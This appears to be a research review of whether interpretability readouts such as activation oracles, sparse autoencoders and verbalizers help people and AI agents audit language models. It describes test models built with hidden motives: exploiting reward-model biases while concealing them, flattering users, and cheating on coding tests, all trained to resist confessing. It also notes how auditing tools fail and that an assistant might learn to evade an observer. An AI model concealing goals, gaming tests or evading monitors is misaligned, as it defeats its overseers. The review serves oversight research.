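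This stand-in had an advantage over any person, because it could compare each candidate with the real activation. The false claims were also about the transcript, which an overseer can check. On the other hand, Denamganaï had to treat the NLA's own description as the true one, and those descriptions often contain false claims, so in some pairs the "true" description may have been little better than the false one. The experiment also covered only one NLA. It still shows that a tool can match descriptions to activations perfectly and be almost useless for checking a particular sentence. A reconstruction score doesn't measure the ability to check a sentence, and the training doesn't reward it. Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for descriptions that help to tell true accounts from false ones.

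Good English makes the problem worse because an overseer who understands a description can easily feel that she has understood the model. She might feel this after reading that the model is deciding to soften bad news, whereas she would know that she didn't understand the code word "whvw".

People make the same mistake about themselves. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), who asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs and asked the participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and explanations of real choices. The experimenters could tell the difference only because they had recorded each choice beforehand.

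For an NLA, the equivalent of that record is an independent way to check the description. Its developers recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound but less useful in the cases where people need it most, since there may be no other method for finding a released model's hidden goal.

### Asking the model instead

An overseer could avoid the separate reader by asking the model about itself. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight openly available models, of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could report a change to their own computation. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered its activations partway through its layers and then asked whether anything had changed. In other runs, called shams, Ferrara asked the same thing without altering anything,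 because a model that always answers yes would otherwise appear to notice every change.

The score was the probability that a randomly chosen altered run got a stronger report of a change than a randomly chosen sham run, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, the score was 0.5007. No model did reliably better than guessing.

For each of these two models, Ferrara trained a linear probe on the activations to separate altered runs from shams and tested it on 48 new cases. The probe was right in 46 of them (95.8%) for Qwen2.5 7B and in 36 (75.0%) for Mistral 7B. Probes that read later layers, closer to where the model produces its answer, made no mistakes on the new cases. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the models' own descriptions in English, and a user could get it from the probe even though the probe's weights are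 unreadable.

The questions were answerable, since a copy of Qwen that Ferrara trained to report changes like these gave the right answer in all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, for directions it hadn't encountered in training. The original Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, but it tended to give a lower confidence when something had. This difference was enough to rank the two kinds of run correctly 64.7% of the time.

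The result has limits. Ferrara's changes were artificial, and a model has had no occasion to learn words for them. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped Claude's internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, its answer often changed to match, so models' reports do depend on some of their internal states. Larger models may also do better, as Ferrara acknowledges. Some models often failed to answer in a readable form, and scoring those failures differently would have changed the result by far more than the tiny amount by which it differed from chance. Still, an overseer can't assume that a model would mention a change in its own processing just because the change is easy to detect from outside.

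### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Overseers would particularly like a readout of the reasoning a model does before it writes anything, because no transcript contains it. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. When a user asks for an immediate answer to a math problem, the model has to do most of the calculation in that pass.

Researchers tested whether verbalizers reveal this work on about 900 competition problems for schoolchildren. They told the target model to answer immediately, took the activation from the last token before the answer, and had an NLA describe it. They then graded the description for signs of the answer and of the steps leading to it. The smallest of the three targets, Qwen2.5 7B, produced almost nothing useful. The table gives the results for the other two on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model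 answered 45 correctly.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps leading to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

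When Gemma was asked for the slope of a line through two points and answered 2, one of the best descriptions contained the slope formula, the intermediate result 14/7 and the answer. Most descriptions were much vaguer and included several numbers and methods unrelated to the problem.

The difference between right and wrong answers could arise even if the descriptions are accurate, because a model that gets a problem wrong may have guessed, leaving no reasoning to find. But the table would look much the same if the verbalizer had recovered parts of the problem and the answer and then made up some steps in between, because it is easier to invent steps to a right answer than to a wrong one. To test how well invented descriptions could perform, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem statements without any activations and asked it to write fake descriptions. The reconstructor rebuilt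 the activation as well from the best of ten fakes as from the real description, though it usually did worse with a single fake.

The reconstructions were also too coarse for details like these. One problem asked how many cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar at 24 cents each. The researchers varied the price and compared each reconstructed activation with the real one. For all three models, the average activation across the different prices was closer to the real one than the NLA's reconstruction was. Gemma's NLA responded to the price, but its errors were larger than the difference a new price made. Better NLAs may overcome this, and the researchers didn't have access to Claude's NLAs.

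One case looked at first like a real discovery. Gemma had to find the smallest whole number n for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the description, it was looking for the smallest "pseudoprime", a non-prime number that passes a common test for primes, and 561 is a well-known example. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, it answered 6.

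Further checks weakened the case. Another language model guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone, so an overseer could have worked out most of what the description said without it. Steering Gemma with edits meant for other problems corrected its answers about as often as steering with the right edit, in roughly one attempt in six, so almost any edit was sometimes enough to change a wrong answer.

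The researchers also tried an activation oracle on Qwen3 8B, giving it the activations from the text of each problem. When they asked what Qwen3 was computing, the oracle reliably wrote a clear, step-by-step solution ending in the correct answer. It seemed to do so just as often for problems that Qwen3 had got badly wrong.

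## Whether readouts help automated investigators

An activation oracle that sometimes gives false answers could still be useful to an investigator who treats those answers as leads to check. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they give a model a secret, such as a hidden goal or an odd habit, and ask an investigator to find it. Because they planted the secret, they can check the investigator's answer, and they can measure the uplift from a readout by running the game with and without it. Automated investigators are better suited to comparing tools because an AI system can play the same game hundreds of times without remembering it, while a person can play only once before knowing the answer.

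### A model that plays to its grader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a test model from earlier research, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of a human judge. The test model tries to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, whether or not the user wants it.

Its makers planted this motive in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to act on biases that this training hadn't rewarded, so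 it had evidently learned the general motive as well as specific habits.

To win, an auditor must establish that the model knows its odd habits exploit documented errors in reward models. Finding one of those habits, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe, is not enough.

In earlier work, automated auditors could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the test model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. That would be little help to a company whose model had picked up a bad motive from a few rare documents, or from no particular document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their sparse autoencoder and their NLA on generic text.

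The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. In different versions of the audit, it could talk to the test model, search the training data, and use the sparse autoencoder or the NLA. Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the root cause in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents without the NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to show a habit, ran the NLA across the reply, and found descriptions of the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases".

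The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias that tied them together. The NLA helped only with that idea. Agents with the NLA did not find significantly more of the model's habits, but they were better at connecting a habit they had already seen to its cause.

With a success rate of 12% to 15%, a single audit will usually fail. If audits succeeded independently of each other, ten of them would produce at least one correct report 72% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 26% without the NLA. But whoever ordered the audits would still have to recognize the correct report.

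### What the auditors already had

The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the test model, so it could have mentioned reward-model biases from memory instead of reading them in an activation. This matters less here than in the experiments with invented people, because that memory came from the model under audit. A description drawn from memory would still be evidence of what that model knows, though not of what it was computing when it added the chocolate.

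Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions depended on the activations. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained other NLAs at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. Their descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never the general idea, although their verbalizers presumably started with the same knowledge.

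The choice of layer weakens the claim that the agents succeeded without inside information. The researchers picked that layer because people who knew the secret had already found the relevant feature there. An auditor of a newly released model would have to guess the layer or train several NLAs, which is expensive.

Access to the right data could also make the NLA unnecessary. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. For them, the NLA gave no benefit and was almost a distraction. The NLA did help agents that could search all the training data. These agents did worse than the first group because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages and looked mainly there.

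The grades also warrant some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using an extended version of a rubric from earlier work. The researchers thought the original undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they gave such evidence more credit and adjusted the new rubric until its grades agreed with their own on 22 reports. The correction is reasonable, but the new rubric favors agents with readouts more than the old one did.

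Activation oracles have succeeded at the simpler game of identifying a secret Taboo word that a model hints at. Karvonen and colleagues describe a successful strategy of reading the concepts active at the token where the model's reply begins and flagging any that appear nowhere in the conversation. If a user has asked about soup and the oracle's output includes "moon", then "moon" is a good guess. Similar strategies work on models with the planted reward-model motive.

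### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Results from one or two test models may depend on how their makers trained them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors. The behaviors include always flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers the tests look for.

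The researchers taught each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behavior, and others from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The milder method used good examples of evasive replies, and the tougher one also penalized confessions. Applying each combination of these methods to 14 behaviors produced 56 models.

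The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Every version could chat with the model under audit, and most also had one extra tool. At the end of each game, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and won if any was right. Each version played 16 games per model, for a total of nearly 900.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Games won |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
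| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, with the same helper | 53.2% |
| Replies whose first words the helper chooses | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box tools, meaning they need no access to activations. They get the model to write something outside its usual role. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. When one of these tools made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and usually found the favoritism. No tool that used activations helped with this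 behavior.

Five tools did use activations. Two steered the model, and three were readouts: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to a middle layer to see which words the model favors at that point. How much the five tools helped depended on how the model had learned its behavior.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of the five activation tools on the win rate |
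|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | Within 1 point of zero |
| Invented documents | Tougher | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Tougher | −3.8 points |

The activation oracle was one of the two best of these tools. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on average with any type of model. No tool of any kind raised the win rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and had the tougher training against confession.

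Readouts clearly helped in some cases, despite these averages. One model criticizes AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. When the model had learned this behavior from documents and received the milder training against confession, an agent that could only chat with it found the behavior in 1 of 16 games. The agent found it in 8 games with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 games with the activation oracle, almost as many as the 15 with either of two black-box tools.

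### Good evidence that an agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without running an investigation. They gave a tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten guesses. They also had a grader that knew the answer count how often the tool's outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

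Part of the gap comes from agents neglecting their tools. Agents that could make the model continue raw text never did so in two-thirds of their games. When agents could choose the first words of the model's reply, they often chose words it would probably have written anyway. A helper model that wrote many varied prompts for them removed much of this difficulty.

Noisy tools also distracted agents from methods that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself. Steering a model toward honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, which led agents to investigate those faults.

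Even relevant evidence can be hard to turn into the right guess. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder readout included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. An agent that already suspected cheating could have recognized this as a clue. Most agents saw the readout but didn't infer cheating from it, and instead asked the model general questions about puzzles and code.

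AuditBench may understate how much readouts can help, because its agent couldn't choose where to use them. The sparse autoencoder, oracle and logit lens returned results from the same 50 general prompts every time. The agents in the NLA audit could first get the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the activations from that reply. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, but they conclude that a new way of looking inside a model needs much more work to become a useful tool.

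### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

The models that companies release do many small, odd things for reasons nobody knows, and they don't usually have a single, deliberately planted secret. Karvonen and colleagues tested readouts on unexplained behaviors like these, where the first difficulty is finding out the right answers.

Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a short program that picks random numbers. The program's function multiplied a random fraction by a parameter named "max", rounded down, and added a parameter named "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 out of 30 replies, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or something similar. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 reply out of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

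The researchers found cases like this with an automated pipeline called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It takes prompts mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots and works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
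3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes. After each edit, the model answers 30 more times, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weakly supported cases.

The researchers then turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, since the agent had thought each edit worth testing. The researchers removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result didn't repeat. Keeping these claims in did not alter the main conclusion.

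A second AI system, the predictor, read the original transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, it had no other information. In the other versions, it could use a readout up to five times before answering. It could question an activation oracle, or choose up to 32 tokens at a time and get NLA descriptions or sparse autoencoder features for them. It couldn't edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would amount to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

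The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each number is the chance that the predictor ranked a random true claim above a random false one (AUROC), so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
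| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the readouts improved any predictor's score, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini's. They also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3 8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of uses allowed for each tool and the number of tokens, but the differences from Opus's score with the transcript alone ranged only from −0.012 to +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better instructions and settings for each tool, but it found none that helped.

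### Why the descriptions did not help

The readouts did affect the predictions. The NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that a chatbot has to reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave this a 50% chance. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the difference between models that can write and models that can't, so the predictor took this as evidence that the reminder wouldn't work and lowered its estimate to 25%. The reminder didn't change the recommendation.

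In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor accepted this explanation and wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter, from 56% to 32%.

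The descriptions almost never connected a cause to its effect. For each of 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the NLA output explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behavior, and it did for only 3 (0.6%). Choosing different tokens wouldn't have helped much, because the figure was only 1.2% even when they checked every token in the transcripts.

Weaker clues were more common. The NLA's output contained at least one for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. A predictor who knows these rates and starts by giving a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 61% when she finds a clue and lower it to 43% when she doesn't. But most of the clues repeated what was already in the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions changed the score by 0.001.

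The predictors also seem to have treated missing clues as stronger evidence than they were. Most of the answers that changed after a readout moved toward "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for a net loss of about 2 points. In one example, Gemma had to introduce a tabloid story with the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it wrote about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity work from its introduction. The NLA's description of the word "Crew" didn't mention charity, and the predictor lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would have this effect from 34% to 20%. By the rates above, finding no clue would have justified lowering it only to about 28%.

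Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, or that current tools may fail to extract it. The first explanation is worth taking seriously because whether "Crew" caused the charity story depends on what Gemma would have written without that word, and the activations come from a run that included it. To answer from the activations, a reader would need to know how the rest of the network responds to them. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader could do, since the effects of some of these edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

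### Planted secrets and ordinary causes

The NLA audit found that NLAs helped AI investigators and the CHIVE experiment found no benefit, although both gave the investigators a fair chance to use them. One likely reason is that a planted secret looks out of place. Nothing in a request for an omelette recipe suggests reward models, so a description that mentions them stands out even among many false details. In the CHIVE experiment, the word "max" in the prompt caused Gemma's programming mistake. A description that mentions "max" gives the predictor no new information, and the predictor still has to work out whether the word affected Gemma's output.

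The investigators also had different jobs. An auditor looking for a hidden motive has to think of the right idea, and one good description may be enough to suggest it. In the CHIVE experiment, the claim already includes both the possible cause and the behavior, so investigators have little use for a tool that suggests ideas and would benefit much more from one that could confirm or rule them out.

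The test models' training probably matters too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces that simple interpretability methods can read, especially if the training used invented documents. In AuditBench, activation tools helped most with models trained on such documents and least with those given the tougher training against confession. The model in the NLA audit also learned about its motive from invented documents, so the audit's success rate may reflect a fairly favorable case, although AuditBench didn't test NLAs and the two studies used different investigators.

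An accidentally misaligned model could resemble either kind. If it had a general motive that rarely appears in what users write, a readout might reveal something out of place, as in the NLA audit. The CHIVE results would be a better guide if its bad behavior came from many small responses to details in its prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models with many kinds of training because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

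### Suggesting explanations and choosing between them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses. Researchers starting an audit may have only vague ideas about why a model did something, and a probe or an oracle is of limited use until they know what to ask. For Claude's unexpected answers in Russian, the team finds it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to what the NLA showed. They also think an unprompted description is better evidence than an oracle's answer, since a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" gives the oracle a hint.

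If this defense is right, the CHIVE experiment tests the wrong skill. Karvonen and colleagues reply that investigators may not need a readout to think of hypotheses either. They described four behaviors that the NLA paper had explained, leaving out the causes. Two Claude models whose training data ended before the paper appeared then gave their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each. The table shows how many of the ten attempts had the published cause as the first guess or among the first three.

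| Behavior and published cause | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in the wrong language, because of faulty training data | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring a tool's result, because the model had worked out its own answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Completing a rhyme, by choosing the last word in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
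| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct working, because it had memorized a wrong label | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Someone who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which might have made the causes easier to guess. Earlier research had also reported rhyme planning in Claude Haiku 3.5, so the models might have known about it. Despite these reservations, most of the result still holds. In the case of the repeated wrong answer, Anthropic's researchers suspected memorization before they used the NLA, and its output supported that suspicion. Auditors use readouts the same way when they look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

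Checking an explanation may take much more work than guessing it, so an investigator with five possible explanations has to decide which to pursue. In the Russian case, the NLA gave the researchers a reason to search the training data for one particular fault. This was a real contribution to choosing between hypotheses, which is what the CHIVE experiment measures. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model's first 10 to 100 guesses will nearly always include a roughly correct explanation, so they think the ability to pick the right one is worth improving.

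Sheshadri and colleagues seem to disagree, writing that checking a hypothesis is easy and thinking of the right one is hard, but the two groups are describing different situations. In AuditBench, the agent doesn't know what the model does wrong and has to search among everything the model might do. In the CHIVE experiment, the investigator already knows the strange behavior and only has to find its cause. Karvonen and colleagues accept that readouts may be good at suggesting what a specially trained model is hiding, or at finding odd cases among many transcripts.

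### Training a model to answer questions about itself

Developers can train the model itself to answer an investigator's questions instead of attaching a separate reader. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a role called the observer to Qwen3.6 27B, alongside the user and assistant roles. The observer answers questions about the assistant in turns hidden from the assistant. It uses the same weights as the assistant and can draw on the whole transcript and the activations that the assistant computed.

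The researchers first trained the observer to predict facts about the assistant's next reply, and to explain replies the assistant had written under instructions the observer couldn't see, such as "talk like a pirate". They then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct predictions, including predictions about edited prompts they produced with CHIVE. Throughout, additional training kept the assistant's behavior close to the original.

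They tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior it hadn't been trained on, such as changing a moral judgment to please the user or falsely claiming to have run code. The comparison included a larger model that read only the transcript.

| Who judged the assistant's replies | Average AUROC, answering immediately |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Separate model with only the transcript | 0.828 |
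| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| The assistant itself, asked directly | 0.776 |

Readouts gave no such improvement over a transcript in the CHIVE experiment. The gains here were largest for flattering judgments and for estimates that the assistant's values had influenced. In both cases, the transcript contains the reply but not what the assistant would have written if the user had expressed no opinion or the question had not involved values. The observer's advantage disappeared when the researchers let each judge reason before stating a probability, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the transcript reader 0.822. The researchers suspect that stating a single rounded probability loses information, but in practice an overseer would probably want to use a transcript reader that can reason.

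It is also unclear how much access to the assistant's internals helps the observer. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But the transcript reader scored much higher without this training, so the training may have suited those two models badly. In a similar comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. They found that neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. The training did make both models much better at the task, roughly matching Claude Opus 4.8 with the transcript.

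The observer's training also made the assistant more forthcoming. When the researchers questioned the assistant directly, it scored 0.776 before the training and 0.892 after it, almost as high as the observer's 0.899 on the retrained model. An overseer who could retrain a model this way might therefore have little need for a separate observer.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested only one model, used only yes-or-no questions, and included just 40 cases of cheating on code. It did not test models with planted secrets like those in AuditBench. Such models would be a harder test for an observer that shares the assistant's weights, because training that corrupts the assistant may also corrupt the observer. For the same reason, the researchers advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might then learn to evade the observer.

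## Whether readouts help people

AI investigators can show whether a readout contains information a capable reader can use, but people still decide whether to release a model. A tool that helps an AI agent may not help them, and they may benefit from a tool that agents neglect. The direct test is to give people the same task, some with the readout and some without it.

Everything else must be the same for both groups, which is hard to arrange in an auditing game. Suppose one team can only chat with a model, while another also has its weights, its training data and a sparse autoencoder. If only the better-equipped team finds the hidden goal, its success doesn't show that the autoencoder helped. In the NLA audit, AI agents with the right part of the training data found the fictional paper almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA. People with the same data might find it just as fast.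 A fair test would need several teams with the data but no interpretability tools.

Researchers also have to choose which effect to measure. A readout can make people feel informed, help them describe the model correctly, help them predict what it will do, or improve their decisions. Experiments with people have found some of these effects without the others.

### Browsing a model's features

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool that shows people features from a version of BERT, an early language model. This version sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The features come from a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token. The tool ranks features by how the model classifies the articles that activate them. A user who wants to know why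 the model mistakes science articles for business ones can ask for the features that most often accompany that mistake and read snippets of the articles.

Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders explored the model with the tool for 30 minutes, filled in a usability questionnaire and gave interviews. They rated the tool 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "Good" on the questionnaire's scale. But the study was a pilot to improve the tool, with no comparison group without the features and no measure of what the students learned about the model, so it doesn't show whether the features informed them.

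The interviews show some difficulties people have with feature lists. When a feature often accompanied mistakes, the students couldn't always tell from a snippet whether the model was wrong or somebody had mislabeled the article. Snippets could also mislead them about what activates a feature, because its activation can depend on words elsewhere in the article. For the same reason, a user who copied a snippet into the tool's test box might get a different result.

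Showing only the strongest activations can make a feature look more specific than it is. One feature's strongest activations were all on text about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones were on text about international conflict in general. Another feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle but also to the word "shuttled" in an article that wasn't about space. An overseer who saw only the strongest activations would have labeled both features too narrowly.

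### Feeling informed

The students' good opinion of the tool is weak evidence that it informed them, because people can be confident in explanations they have misunderstood. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists using two popular tools that explain models trained on tables of data. The tools chart how much each input, such as a person's age or education, raises or lowers a prediction. The study's models used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

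The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with one of the tools. They had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the models' predictions jump at 38. Only 4 of the 11 noticed anything suspicious. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or doubt as noticing. Yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

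Some participants trusted a tool because it was publicly available and other people used it. Similarly, an auditor could easily trust a readout because it came from a well-known laboratory, especially if she had no time to look up the readout's error rates.

In a larger survey, the researchers asked 197 data scientists what the axes of the charts represented. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% of participants accurately described the axis that showed an input's score. About half showed no understanding of it, and many of the others only repeated the axis title. Someone who can't explain what the score represents could still use the chart for simpler purposes, such as finding the most important input.

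As a kind of placebo, the researchers also showed about half of the survey participants a chart with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. If only the presence of a chart mattered, the rearrangement should have made no difference.

| What participants rated | Effect of the scrambled charts |
|---|---|
| Whether the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference |
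| Whether the model was reasonable | Lower ratings |
| Whether the model was ready to deploy | No significant difference |

The content of the charts evidently mattered somewhat. But the participants who saw scrambled charts lost confidence in the model rather than in the explanations, even though the explanations were at fault. An auditor who reads a confabulated sentence from a verbalizer could make the same mistake and suspect the model of something it never did.

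Participants' doubts about the model also did little to change their willingness to deploy it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. People who had used machine learning for longer, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower ratings. That is encouraging for companies that train their auditors, although Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and it shows only a correlation.

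A scrambled chart gives people false information instead of none, so it isn't a pure placebo. Random highlights come closer, and in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, they produced most of the apparent benefit of real highlights. Researchers could test an NLA similarly with three groups of auditors. One group would get no descriptions, another would get the real ones, and the third would get descriptions of activations from unrelated conversations. If the unrelated descriptions raised scores as much as the real ones, the benefit probably came from something like spending longer on each transcript.

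### Describing the model

Asking people to describe a model is a better test than asking how confident they feel, provided that researchers know the right description. To ensure that they did, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues invented two animals made of blocks, Peekies and Stretchies, for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022). One pair of legs is tucked inward on a Peeky and extended outward on a Stretchy. The researchers generated thousands of pictures in which the animals' color and block shape also hinted at which animal it was, then trained a classifier on them.

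The researchers could redraw any picture with one thing changed, which let them measure what the classifier relied on. Changing the legs flipped its answer 42% of the time, changing the color 7% and changing the blocks' shape 4%. Changing the background flipped it nearly 3% of the time, but in no consistent direction.

The main experiment had 240 participants, who had to say which attributes were relevant to the classifier. Each participant saw one of three displays:

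- a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how strongly the classifier favored one animal or the other
- pictures altered step by step to change the classifier's answer
- "concepts", which were patterns in the classifier's activations, illustrated by pictures with the relevant regions highlighted

The concepts resemble sparse autoencoder features because an algorithm found them in the activations and people had to work out their meaning from examples. Participants with the plain grid did better than those with the concepts and about as well as those with the altered pictures, although the altered pictures helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The grid needed no access to activations. It was also not an especially strong baseline, because participants in an earlier 50-person test had struggled to find both planted hints with it.

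The concepts were not very good, however. Even the five that the researchers chose for their connection to the classifier's answer correlated with it at only 0.21 to 0.34. The experiment shows that people can learn less from a display of activations than from a well-arranged set of outputs, but they might have learned more from a tool that found better concepts.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) avoided the problem of bad explanations by making ideal ones themselves. They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and showed them photographs, along with the answers of two models meant to detect trains and buses. One model had learned from wrong labels and detected cars instead. Some participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a model. Others saw "oracle" maps,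 which the researchers drew by simple rules so that the difference between the two models' highlights always showed which model to choose.

For each of 12 pictures, participants had to pick the model more likely to be right. Those without explanations chose correctly 67.8% of the time, and those who had the oracle throughout did so 75.6% of the time. With only about six people in each group, a difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The study can't rule out that ideal explanations help, but they didn't make the answer obvious.

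The participants' written descriptions help explain why. Nobody had told them the rules behind the oracle, and they interpreted it in very different ways. One thought a model was looking for "long horizontal smears", while another thought the two models focused on different things, such as people or cars. The highlights also affected which facts people noticed, in this task and in another where they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer.

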